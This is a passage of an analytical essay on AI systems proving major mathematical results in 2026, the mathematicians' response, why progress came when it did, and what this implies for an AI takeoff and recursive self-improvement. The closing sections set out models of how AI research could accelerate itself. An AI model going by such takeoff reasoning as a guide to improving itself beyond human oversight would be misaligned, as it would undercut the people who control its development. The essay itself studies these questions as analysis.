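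The Association for Human Mathematics, a professional group based in the United States, went further on 8 October and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The group called the release of more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power, not scholarship. La Nación's *Más de 800 matemáticos cuestionan a OpenAI* reports the group's argument that mathematical progress requires expertise, which people acquire by writing and by thinking rigorously. If AI does both, the group argues, students lose the practice they need to become experts. The group also says that a flood of papers with AI coauthors is straining journals.

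Its membership grew from 752 to more than 1,000 during October. According to *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*, "vegetarian" members refuse to work with AI companies or to write papers, lecture notes and books with chatbots, while "vegans" use no AI in their research. Sam Raskin of Yale chose the vegetarian pledge because he was unsure about occasional use for simple tasks. He also says that some leading mathematicians take money from Anthropic or OpenAI without necessarily disclosing it, which he calls "toxic".

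The boycott might preserve some expertise, but a thousand members cannot stop the companies from running their own models on any published problem. The boycott would put more pressure on the companies if they need outside mathematicians to select problems and explain results, as OpenAI's use of an advisory group suggests.

Terence Tao, who shared the association's statement, said in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October that "blind optimization of problem-solving alone is now actively harmful" to mathematics in the long term, The Indian Express reports. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a landscape but are not their destination. In his view, what mathematicians learn from failed attempts and partial progress can be more valuable than the solution. If an AI system finds a solution too soon, people may abandon other approaches before those lead to new ideas.

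The work on Navier–Stokes supports part of this argument. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not solved the problem when OpenAI's agents adopted much of their strategy, so their partial progress was useful even to the AI system that overtook them. If people stop producing such work, future systems may have less to build on. But OpenAI's agents also made partial progress of their own, on the Euler equations. Companies could also replace some of the exploration people no longer do by publishing their models' failed attempts, which OpenAI has not done for its October release.

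### The replies

OpenAI says it drew on the advisory group's recommendations when it published the October results. It rejected one request, to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. OpenAI said, as quoted by Hindustan Times, that such tests help it develop tools for mathematics and other sciences sooner. This explains the testing, but not why mathematicians should have to wait for access to the models. VietNamNet reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged a total of $15 million to a fund for mathematicians. That is only a few times what OpenAI spent on computing for Navier–Stokes.

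Some mathematicians welcome the tools. Kaneenika Sinha of the Indian Institute of Science Education and Research in Pune uses AI to find examples, connect ideas and think of research questions. She adds in The Indian Express' *'Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee'* that it could help students in places with few teachers, as long as they don't leave the thinking to it. Some students used the October release to learn which problems were open in the fields that interested them. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich suggested treating the release like a dead mathematician's notebook of results, which others have to make sense of.

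The comparison works for a single notebook, but AI, unlike a dead mathematician, can keep producing new ones. Gowers fears that within a decade or two the literature could grow enormously, with no community left that truly understands it. Daniel Litt likewise told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that human expertise in mathematics might be "totally lost".

In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that the success of theorem-proving programs has obscured a broader vision of what AI can do for mathematics. Current uses of AI provide some evidence for this. Nat Sothanaphan turned a Lean proof into readable text with ChatGPT's help, and the academics in OpenAI's study used it mainly for reading and writing. If AI becomes as good at explaining proofs as it is at finding them, mathematicians might understand results faster too.

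### Is understanding part of the output?

Many of the critics see understanding as the purpose of mathematics. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) describes human understanding as the product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs as its residue. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) similarly calls expanding human understanding the primary goal. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London regards the Riemann proof as largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures that people built, but she insists that mathematicians need to know why a result is true as well as that it is true.

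How much AI has accelerated mathematics depends on whether one accepts this view. As an invented example, suppose a theorem used to take 12 months to find, 3 months to check and another 9 months for other mathematicians to understand, and that AI cuts finding and checking to a day each but leaves understanding as slow as before. The time to find and check the theorem falls from 15 months to two days, but the time until other mathematicians understand it falls only from 24 months to about 9.

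| What counts as output | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A checked proof | 15 months | 2 days | More than 200 times |
| A checked proof that others understand | 24 months | About 9 months | Less than 3 times |

A model that found proofs a thousand times faster would barely change the second row. Only faster understanding could change it much, whether from better explanations, shorter proofs or more readers.

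Neither row is right for every purpose. Kim needed to know only that the Hodge result was true to simplify his work, so understanding its proof was a separate benefit. But the four mathematicians who disproved Erdős's conjecture on sums and products had to understand the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, because knowing only that the conjecture was false would not have led them to try number fields of growing size. A measure that leaves out understanding would miss part of what made their result possible.

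AI systems may not need to wait for people to understand one result before building on it. OpenAI's October proof about equations with solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release. By the first measure, all three count as theorems as soon as Lean accepts them, but by the second, none counts until mathematicians have worked through all three papers.

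## Missing ideas, long horizons, absent feedback or time lags

The AI systems that reached olympiad gold worked on the problems in mid-July 2025. OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture ten months later, on 20 May 2026. Its Navier–Stokes result followed in early September, nearly 14 months after gold, and Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, 16 months after gold. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, exactly six months separate the unit distance and Riemann announcements. The step from the unit distance counterexample to the most famous open problem in mathematics therefore took AI less time than the ten months from olympiad gold to the counterexample.

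The table compares the eight cases, with separate rows for two of the Millennium problems.

| Case and date | Task | Human input | Running time | Checking | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, July 2024 | Six olympiad problems | Formal statements written by hand | 19 seconds to three days per problem | Lean, a geometry program and two judges | 4 of 6 |
| OpenAI and Gemini Deep Think, July 2025 | Six olympiad problems | None reported during the contest | Two 4.5-hour sessions | Human graders | 5 of 6 each |
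| GPT-5 collaborations, 2025 | Parts of research projects | Frequent questions and corrections | Minutes to hours | The human authors | Unknown |
| Aletheia, December 2025 | 700 open Erdős problems | None reported during the run | One week for the whole list | Its own verifier, then mathematicians | 0.3% apparently new full solutions |
| Unit distance conjecture, May 2026 | One open problem | None after the prompt | Not disclosed | An AI grader, then nine mathematicians | Unknown |
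| First Proof, best public model, June and October 2026 | Ten solved but unpublished problems per round | None | Up to 24 hours in June | Referees | 5 of 10, then 7 of 10 |
| OpenAI's October 2026 release | About 4,000 open problems | One prompt for nearly every paper | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average | Lean for 42% of main results by 10 October | 9.3% with a published result |
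| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | One Millennium problem | Staff moved agents and passed on their ideas | 88 hours, with about 10,000 agents in the final group | Lean | Unknown |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | One Millennium problem | A mathematician directed the work | Six weeks | Lean and several other checkers | Unknown |

Five rows give a success rate, each for a list of problems fixed in advance. For the three most celebrated results, nobody outside the companies knows how many comparable problems the same models failed to solve.

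### Missing ideas

W. T. Gowers gave this explanation in November 2025, when he said he did not expect a language model to come up with the main idea for a problem that needed more than the standard techniques of its field. As late as February 2026, Lauren Williams told the Harvard Gazette that AI was "not so good at making a creative leap". If a lack of new ideas was the obstacle, more computing power would have produced more results of a familiar kind, and harder problems would have stayed open until someone found a better way to train models.

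Daniel Litt bet money on a similar view. In March 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, a cofounder of the AI company Mechanize, wagered $250 that by March 2030 AI could write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics* was publishing in 2025. Litt agreed to pay three times as much if he lost, odds that would be fair to someone who gave AI a 25% chance of succeeding. Under the conditions in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), the AI would get no detailed mathematical guidance and could use up to $100,000 of inference compute per paper, and Litt would judge the results.

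By February 2026 Litt expected to lose his bet, according to *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (Marginal Revolution, 2026). He conceded in early August, days after OpenAI published its ten results, although the *Annals* had still not accepted an AI-generated paper. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he recalls that a person with the knowledge of the 2025 models would almost certainly have been doing very good mathematics. The models weren't, so they seemed to lack some other capabilities. Some of these proved much easier to acquire than he had expected, and others proved unnecessary because the models were so far ahead of people in other respects.

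Litt had also assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he now says is "definitely not true". The introduction to *Daniel Litt*, an interview (Li and Litt, 2026), still lists intuition, theory building and identifying the right questions among the models' weaknesses. Litt's experience is evidence against the idea that good research always requires human-like insight, but it is consistent with the view that some kinds of research still require it.

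Counterexamples are the easiest successes to discount. In July 2026 Claude Fable found one to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 conjecture that a certain type of function must also work in reverse. Andrew Blumberg, one of the organizers of First Proof, said it "tells us essentially nothing" about AI, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. The objection is reasonable for the Jacobian conjecture, because machines can check far more polynomials than people can. It is weaker for the unit distance conjecture, where no search through small sets of points would have found the answer, and it doesn't apply to most of the October results, only 21% of which were counterexamples.

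One of those results is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. By symmetry, it has none with real part between 0 and 1/8, so the theorem rules out a quarter of the strip where the nontrivial zeros could lie. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who thought nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Yet the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Litt had told Epoch AI in January that a new technique is arguably a hundred different things put together in some way. If he is right, a model that is very good at combining known methods will sometimes produce what mathematicians would call a new idea.

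The Riemann hypothesis looked like the best test of this. Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians prize such problems because they are fairly sure a solution needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, includes Tao's guess of "maybe 2050" in a list of failed predictions. Tao made it 35 days before the announcement, more than a week after Alpöge and Claude had started work. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

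Alpöge says, however, that he was already combining two very different ideas in a simplified setting, and that he guided Claude from there to the full problem. The proof is therefore weak evidence about whether Claude would have found the right direction alone. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, quotes Tao as saying that mathematicians have "learned almost nothing mathematically" from the work. That may change when someone writes a complete, readable version.

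Scaling up existing training methods may have been enough for some of the 2026 results. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three researchers prepared the gold-level model in a final two-month sprint, using RL methods not specific to mathematics. Agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro later drafted the unit distance argument after many rounds. These examples suggest that much of the ability came from general methods and plenty of computing.

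Other evidence suggests that better training mattered. Earlier versions of AlphaProof's network could not match the final one, however long they searched. Henry Yuen got little from GPT-5.5 on a problem that Astra solved a month later. In September OpenAI said its unreleased model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard. OpenAI has not explained what was different about that training, so the improvement could have come from a new method or from more computing power.

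Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published a record in November of how the perplexity of its models had changed over time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A sudden drop before the 2026 results would suggest an advance in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A smooth decline would not rule out an advance in the reinforcement learning that follows.

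### Long horizons

Litt gave this explanation within days of the gold medals. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2025), he contrasted the hour and a half contestants have for each problem with the months or years good research takes. His list of probable obstacles began with long context, long-term planning and consistency.

In January 2026 he told Epoch AI that the open problems AI had solved by then were about as hard as easy or medium olympiad problems. He said the biggest obstacle to high-quality research, as in other work, was that no model could do a task that takes a person six months. He would not be surprised to see models doing high-quality mathematics once they could manage software projects of that length.

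The unit distance disproof came four months later, in an answer of about three pages. OpenAI hasn't said how long the model worked on it. The October results are better evidence because they used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. This doesn't refute the explanation by itself, because a model can do in three hours what takes a person much longer. For example, in the second round of First Proof, two systems took a day or less to solve a problem that had taken two mathematicians four to five months.

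The landmark results took much more work. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that three hours of ChatGPT Pro corresponds to 1 to 20 million tokens. The Navier–Stokes effort produced about 130 billion, or 6,500 to 130,000 times as many. Most of these tokens came from running many agents rather than from long runs, since the effort lasted less than four days. The work on the Riemann hypothesis continued for six weeks, but a mathematician was there to keep it on course.

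The length of a finished proof doesn't reliably show how long a horizon the work required. Zvi reports that soon after the Riemann proof appeared, Anthropic used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. The shortened version is less than a sixth as long as the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, although proofs can now rely on a much larger Mathlib.

Long horizons may therefore explain why the Millennium problems were resolved after the unit distance conjecture, but they are a less convincing explanation for the ten months before that conjecture was resolved. Litt's January forecast was wrong mainly because good research turned out not to require a model that could work like a person for half a year.

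### Absent feedback

Developers had trained models by rewarding correct final answers, but a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and many theorems have no final answer to check. Shao and colleagues describe this problem in their November 2025 paper on DeepSeekMath-V2, and they also found that models trained this way often accepted proofs with obvious errors. If lack of feedback was the obstacle, models should have improved at research when they became better at judging proofs, and systems that get feedback from the proof checker Lean should have reached important results first.

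The verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to judge prose by imitating experts. If an expert gives a proof a score of e, the verifier predicts v, and the meta-verifier gives the verifier's report a score of m, the verifier's reward is

(1 − |v − e|) · m

An accurate score therefore earns little or no reward if the report describes an error that doesn't exist. Adding the factor m raised the reports' average quality, as scored by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores remained as accurate as before.

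The model that writes proofs needs similar training. When Shao and colleagues asked the model to write and judge a proof in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier could easily find mistakes. After it learned to assess its own proofs honestly, it could usually identify the real problems in those it had failed to complete. This skill lets a model give itself feedback on an open problem.

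Repeated reviews help because each may catch an error the others missed. If a review has a 10% chance of catching a certain error, the chance that 64 independent reviews all miss it is 0.9^64, or about 0.1%. But reviews by copies of the same model aren't really independent, because the copies share the same weaknesses, and all 64 may miss the same error.

The research cases partly support the explanation. In December 2025, most of the answers that passed Aletheia's verifier were still fundamentally flawed. After the first round of First Proof in February, Litt said the models had together solved perhaps eight of the ten problems but had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. By May, OpenAI had an AI grader that correctly picked out the unit distance disproof.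 AI judging may have improved a great deal in those months, but one correct verdict does not show how many wrong answers the grader also approved.

The prediction about Lean was wrong. AlphaProof, Seed-Prover and Aristotle used Lean's responses to decide what to try next. For the unit distance conjecture and Navier–Stokes, the model first found an argument in ordinary language, and Lean only certified the results afterwards, as it did for the existence part of Yang–Mills. OpenAI says its model translated the ten August results into Lean only after people had prepared the manuscripts. It is less clear how Alpöge and Claude used Lean during their six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis.

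Certification still helps readers. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, someone who wants to know what OpenAI proved in August can compare twelve formal statements with the original problems instead of reading all 249 pages. Lean may also have contributed indirectly to the discoveries if OpenAI or Anthropic used it to supply rewards during training, but neither company has described its training in enough detail to tell.

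### Time lags

Joseph Myers came close to this explanation in 2024, when he suggested trying AI systems on a long list of elementary open problems to find overlooked solutions. If the models were already capable enough, results should have come as soon as somebody tried, and older models should be able to reproduce many of the newer results. Delays could come from training a better model, from the company holding it back before releasing it, and from waiting for someone to give it the right problem.

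New models account for a large part of the improvement. In First Proof, the best public models working alone did better in each round of 2026, even though the known proofs grew longer. The Algorithmic Bridge (2026) describes AI at the end of 2025 as better than students at mathematics but worse than professors. But "a better model" is an incomplete explanation, because the newer models may have had more ideas, been able to work for longer or judged their own proofs more accurately. The time lag before a better model arrives can therefore also reflect missing ideas, long horizons or absent feedback.

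Withholding models mainly affected outsiders. OpenAI could use its own models at any time, and an unreleased one disproved the unit distance conjecture, so the company's release schedule cannot explain why that result took ten months.

Some problems stayed open because nobody had asked a model to solve them. Alpöge thanked a friend for asking about the Jacobian conjecture, and Fable found the counterexample during the World Cup final. Fable also solved five of OpenAI's ten August problems within a day when Alpöge tried it on them. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI expanded its testing on open problems only after its models had saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks. It might have found some of the October results sooner if it had expanded the testing earlier.

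Aletheia's run on the Erdős problems in December 2025 was close to the experiment Myers had in mind. The list presumably included the unit distance conjecture, but none of the new solutions was important. One attempt by one system is limited evidence, but if the best models of 2025 had been capable of important research, trying 700 problems should have produced more. Lack of attempts probably delayed results by weeks or a few months in 2026, and explains little of the delay before then.

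### Selection, borrowed work and spending

OpenAI says its model fully solved roughly 5.9% of the problems on its list in October, about twenty times Aletheia's 0.3% ten months earlier. The difference is not a reliable measure of how much AI improved, because the two lists contained different problems and OpenAI chose which of its results to publish. Epoch AI aptly calls the recent successes an "existence proof", since they establish that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics, but not how often it would succeed on a typical problem.

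The autumn results also influenced one another. According to Zvi, Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann hypothesis begins on 6 October with OpenAI's announcement of a result called the Stepanov determinant, so Claude and Alpöge may have benefited from OpenAI's published work. It is harder to assess whether anyone used unpublished work. Mint notes that Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had used both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude for their results on fluids. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw those results before publication.

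A rumour at least prompted OpenAI to start its work on the Millennium problems. Tao complained in September (quoted in Willison, 2026) that the mere rumour of someone working on a problem could now trigger a massive AI effort to solve it first. He feared that researchers would stop sharing promising directions. Such rumours also distort any measure of AI's speed, because companies spend the most on a problem when they have reason to think someone is close to solving it.

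Spending rose sharply in the same period. Finding the Navier–Stokes proof cost far more than all ten August results together, and far more than the $100,000 per paper that Litt and Besiroglu had allowed. Some of the progress between August and September therefore came from a company spending thousands of times as much on a single problem, and a model that costs the same to run as its predecessor may not improve on it as much.

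### Where the explanations overlap

Litt noticed a tension in his own account when he spoke to Epoch AI. He had said that models lacked good ideas, but also that they might do good research once they could work for six months. He resolved it by suggesting that ideas come partly from time spent on a problem. He seldom solves a problem through a brilliant insight alone, and an answer that comes to him in the middle of the night usually follows months of thinking. He was not sure whether time was all that was needed. To the extent that it is, models lack good ideas because they cannot yet work on a problem for long enough.

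Feedback and horizon length are also hard to separate. Suppose a model gets each step of an argument right 99% of the time. It will complete 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about 0.004% of the time. If it learns to find and repair nine out of ten of its mistakes, each step is right 99.9% of the time, and its chance of completing 1,000 steps rises to about 37%. Better feedback has made its horizon ten times as long. Someone who sees only the finished proofs could not tell whether the model had become better at checking its work or at keeping a long argument consistent.

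The evidence so far fits a combination of causes. Most of the ten months before the unit distance result probably went into developing better models, and they plausibly improved in part by getting better at judging proofs. The Millennium problems then required much more sustained work. Missing ideas remain a good explanation for what AI has not yet done, especially in areas that need new theory, but the evidence has gone against the claim that models could not connect known methods in surprising ways.

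OpenAI could test these explanations directly if it still has its gold-level model from July 2025. The model predates the new proofs, so it cannot have learned them in training. OpenAI could run it without internet access on a random sample of the 4,000 problems and then change one condition at a time.

| Condition | What a high success rate would suggest |
|---|---|
| The 2025 model with a three-hour budget | Nobody had tried the right problems |
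| The same model with a much larger budget | It had needed more time |
| The same model with a one-sentence hint | It had lacked an idea |
| The same model with a reliable checker for each step | It had lacked feedback |
| A 2026 model with a three-hour budget | Training had improved |

The last comparison would still not show what had improved in training. To find out, OpenAI would have to retrain a model without one of the changes it made, which would be far more expensive. The records of the failed attempts on the October problems would provide evidence at a lower cost.

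Outsiders can run smaller tests. Epoch AI runs each new model four times on every problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems, with a budget of a million output tokens per attempt. It also hopes to copy techniques from recent discoveries and measure how much they help. A fixed budget makes it easier to compare generations of models fairly. But a million tokens is at the bottom of the range Leech and colleagues estimate for an average October result, so these tests provide little evidence about problems that require weeks of work.

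## What mathematics shows about acceleration by thought alone

An AI takeoff would be a period of very rapid improvement in AI, with AI itself doing most of the work. People who expect one can use the proofs of 2026 as evidence. AI made mathematical thinking fast and cheap, and solutions to famous problems soon followed. AI research also consists largely of thinking, so AI should speed it up too. Because that research produces better AI, each advance should bring the next one sooner.

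The easiest claim to accept is that AI can think quickly and with few resources. Axios' *AI is changing math* reports that Claude used about 60 subagents, a day and a half and 31 million output tokens when it failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis but improved a related bound. In the same article, Terence Tao predicts that mathematics will move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". But the argument also assumes that faster thinking speeds up a whole field, that AI research resembles mathematics, and that gains in AI research are large enough to keep producing further gains.

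### Speeding up part of the work

Suppose AI makes a share s of some work k times as fast and leaves the rest as slow as before. If the whole job used to take one year, it now takes (1 − s) + s/k years, so the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to estimate how much extra processors will speed up a program. The last column of the table shows the upper limit on the overall speedup, however large k is.

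| Share of the work that AI speeds up (s) | How many times faster (k) | Speed-up of the whole | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,000 | about 91 | 100 |
| 60% | 100 | about 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1,000 | about 2 | 2 |

AI is ten times as fast in the bottom row as in the middle one, but the whole job speeds up less because AI helps with a smaller part of it.

Mathematics could belong in the top row or near the middle one, depending on what counts as output. If a checked proof is enough, nearly all the work is finding and checking it, and AI can speed up both. If other mathematicians also have to understand the proof, s, the share of the work that AI can speed up, is much smaller. In the invented example of a theorem that took 24 months, finding and checking took 62.5% of the time, so even if AI did both instantly, the whole process would be at most 2.7 times as fast.

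If AI also halved the nine months that other mathematicians needed to understand the proof, the overall speed-up would rise to about 5 times. If it cut that time to a quarter, the speed-up would rise to about 11 times.

The formula assumes that the stages follow one another and that the work itself stays the same, but neither assumption fully holds in mathematics. Stages can overlap, as when Dongryul Kim used the Hodge result before he knew whether anyone understood its proof. Cheap thinking also makes new kinds of work worthwhile. Nobody would have paid specialists to spend months on each of 4,000 open problems, but OpenAI could afford to run a model on all of them. The formula leaves out this new work because it measures only how much faster the old work gets done.

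### The bet on olympiad gold

Years earlier, two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had tried to connect the olympiad with takeoff. Christiano gave more weight to a gradual takeoff, with fast economic growth that everyone could see before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky thought a sudden jump, or hard takeoff, more likely. The olympiad was one of the few questions they could find on which their views implied different forecasts for the next few years.

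Christiano published the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They bet on whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad could win gold under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

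Yudkowsky and Christiano staked "epistemic credit", meaning how much weight other people should give each man's judgement. Yudkowsky gave AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so he would gain one bit of credit if it happened. Christiano gave AI not winning gold a probability of 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%, so Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit if it didn't win.

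AI reached gold in July 2025, and a comment under the post reports that Christiano confirmed he had lost. But his other forecast, that there was less than a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those contests, held up. He counted Problem 3 as the hardest if Problem 6 was geometry, or if Problem 6 was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics. Otherwise he counted Problem 6. By this rule, the hardest problem in 2025 was the one about Matilda's tiles, which no system solved. In 2024, AlphaProof solved Problem 6 but not Problem 3, and Problem 3 counts as the hardest that year because it was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra.

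Christiano had also said that he would change his mind less if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. Both conditions were met, so by his own standard the medals justified a smaller shift towards hard takeoff than from 30% to 50%.

He also listed limits on what the bet could test. His forecast came from intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in theorem proving, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. After the 2025 result, one reader admitted to having "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

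The result surprised other forecasters too. In a 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters, the superforecasters gave gold by July 2025 a probability of 2.3% and the AI experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across the olympiad and three other AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

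Across all 38 settled questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the tournament doesn't support trusting the experts more about takeoff as well. Both groups had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air. People's accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. The olympiad result is good evidence that forecasters underestimated AI at mathematics, but it is weak evidence about what happens once AI is good at it.

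### How much thinking can buy

The theoretical dispute is partly about the size of s. Yudkowsky's argument for a fast takeoff depends on high returns to cognition. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked how much extra ability a system would gain if it used its existing ability to improve itself. He used human evolution as evidence that the returns need not shrink quickly. A human brain is only about three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but humans can do far more.

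AlphaProof offers some support for acceleration by thought alone, because better training achieved what far more search could not. But people designed that training, so this is not evidence that a system can improve itself.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put more emphasis on what limits intelligence. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he suggested considering the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much extra intelligence helps with a task when other things are also scarce. The limits he listed included slow experiments, missing data, systems too complex to predict, and laws and institutions that slow people down. He still thought AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That tenfold speed-up requires s to be at least 90%, a high share for a science that depends on living cells and clinical trials. Amodei argued that intelligence would gradually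 make it possible to get around many of these limits, so s would rise over time.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the main limits lie outside the model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to take decades because organizations have to change how they work and often learn from experience.

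The evidence from mathematics on acceleration by thought alone is mixed. Refereeing was a limit outside the model, and Lean removed much of that limit within a few months in 2026. But volunteers had spent years building Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, before any AI system could use it this way. The time people need to understand a proof has been much harder to reduce.

Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the success in mathematics will carry over to other sciences. According to Axios, he told a meeting that many parts of science are "a combination of engineering plus mathematics", and that models could be "once-in-a-generation scientists" in key fields within 12 months. If he is right about what science consists of, how far thought alone can speed it up depends largely on how much of it is engineering, which involves materials, factories and safety tests.

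### Cryptography, where theorems have users

Cryptography is a good place to look for practical effects, because the security of real systems depends on certain mathematical problems being hard. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers about lattice encryption, drawing on work by unreleased Claude models. Lattices are grids of points in many dimensions, and governments are adopting encryption that uses them because they expect it to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a method that would, in theory, weaken some of the mathematics behind two American standards.

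The method poses no threat to anyone's data. It beats older methods only for keys far larger than those in use, according to Anthropic's statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). Three researchers who had reviewed the paper called the attack completely impractical in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). It would require a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication also matters mainly at sizes far beyond ordinary use.

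The papers did change what experts believe. Anthropic said that one of them lowered its long-term confidence in the structured lattices behind the two standards, while the other three raised its confidence in lattices without that structure. Anthropic still considers the standards among the strongest available. A group of 21 independent cryptographers and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to keep moving to the new encryption and to build systems that can switch encryption methods quickly, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

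Changing encryption methods is slow. The US government's most important systems have until the end of 2030 to change how they exchange keys and until the end of 2031 to change their digital signatures, and the rest have until 2035. Applications and devices often contain their own encryption, so many need separate updates. If finding a weakness took one year and replacing the affected software took nine, s would be 10%, and even an AI system that found the weakness instantly would make the whole process only 11% faster. Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits this case well. However, an attacker doesn't have to replace any software. If a practical weakness did turn up, an attack could proceed as fast as the attacker could work it out, while the defence would take years.

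### Is AI research like mathematics?

AI research resembles mathematics in that most of it happens at a keyboard and a program can score many of the results. The big difference is that a proof is complete once someone has checked it, whereas an idea for training a better model remains a guess until someone trains a model with it, which takes chips as well as thought. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest went into experiments.

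People disagree about how much the need for experiments limits a takeoff. If experiments and thinking have to grow together, a company that adds a million AI researchers without adding chips will leave most of them waiting for results. Those who expect a fast takeoff reply that better researchers choose better experiments, run them on a smaller scale and waste fewer of them on bugs. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments, but their findings were inconclusive.

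Small experiments are a good substitute only if their results hold for large models. There is evidence that many of the best ideas in AI pay off mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which a model's capability C depends on the quality of its algorithms A and its training compute T:

C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles C from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 then has no effect until the company buys more compute. Real progress is unlikely to be this rigid. It may also look more dependent on scale than it needs to be, because companies that expect more compute every year have little reason to look for ideas that work without it.

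AI may also speed up only the parts of AI research that most resemble mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that rapid progress will stay "narrow", confined to tasks whose results are easy to check, such as mathematics, coding and making algorithms more efficient. Some of those tasks have limited room for improvement. If a piece of software already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, no AI can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. If training also depends on something that AI cannot yet improve, that part would eventually account for most of the cost of training, as in Amdahl's law, and progress would slow after an initial spurt.

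By this account, the results of 2026 are what one would expect at the start of a narrow acceleration. One would also expect them at the start of a broad acceleration if the easily checked tasks came first, so mathematics alone can't distinguish the two.

Mathematics also lacks the feedback loop that distinguishes takeoff, in which AI research produces the AI that does the next round of research. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis may help people prove other theorems, but it does not make Claude a better mathematician. Mathematics can therefore show that AI can do difficult intellectual work quickly, but the strength of the loop has to be measured inside AI companies.

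### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if a company stopped adding people and chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × e × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, e is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that is one index point better, and c is the number of index points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has the effort put into improving it, so r is about 1. Judging from the data, c is about 6.5. The condition therefore holds if e is greater than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

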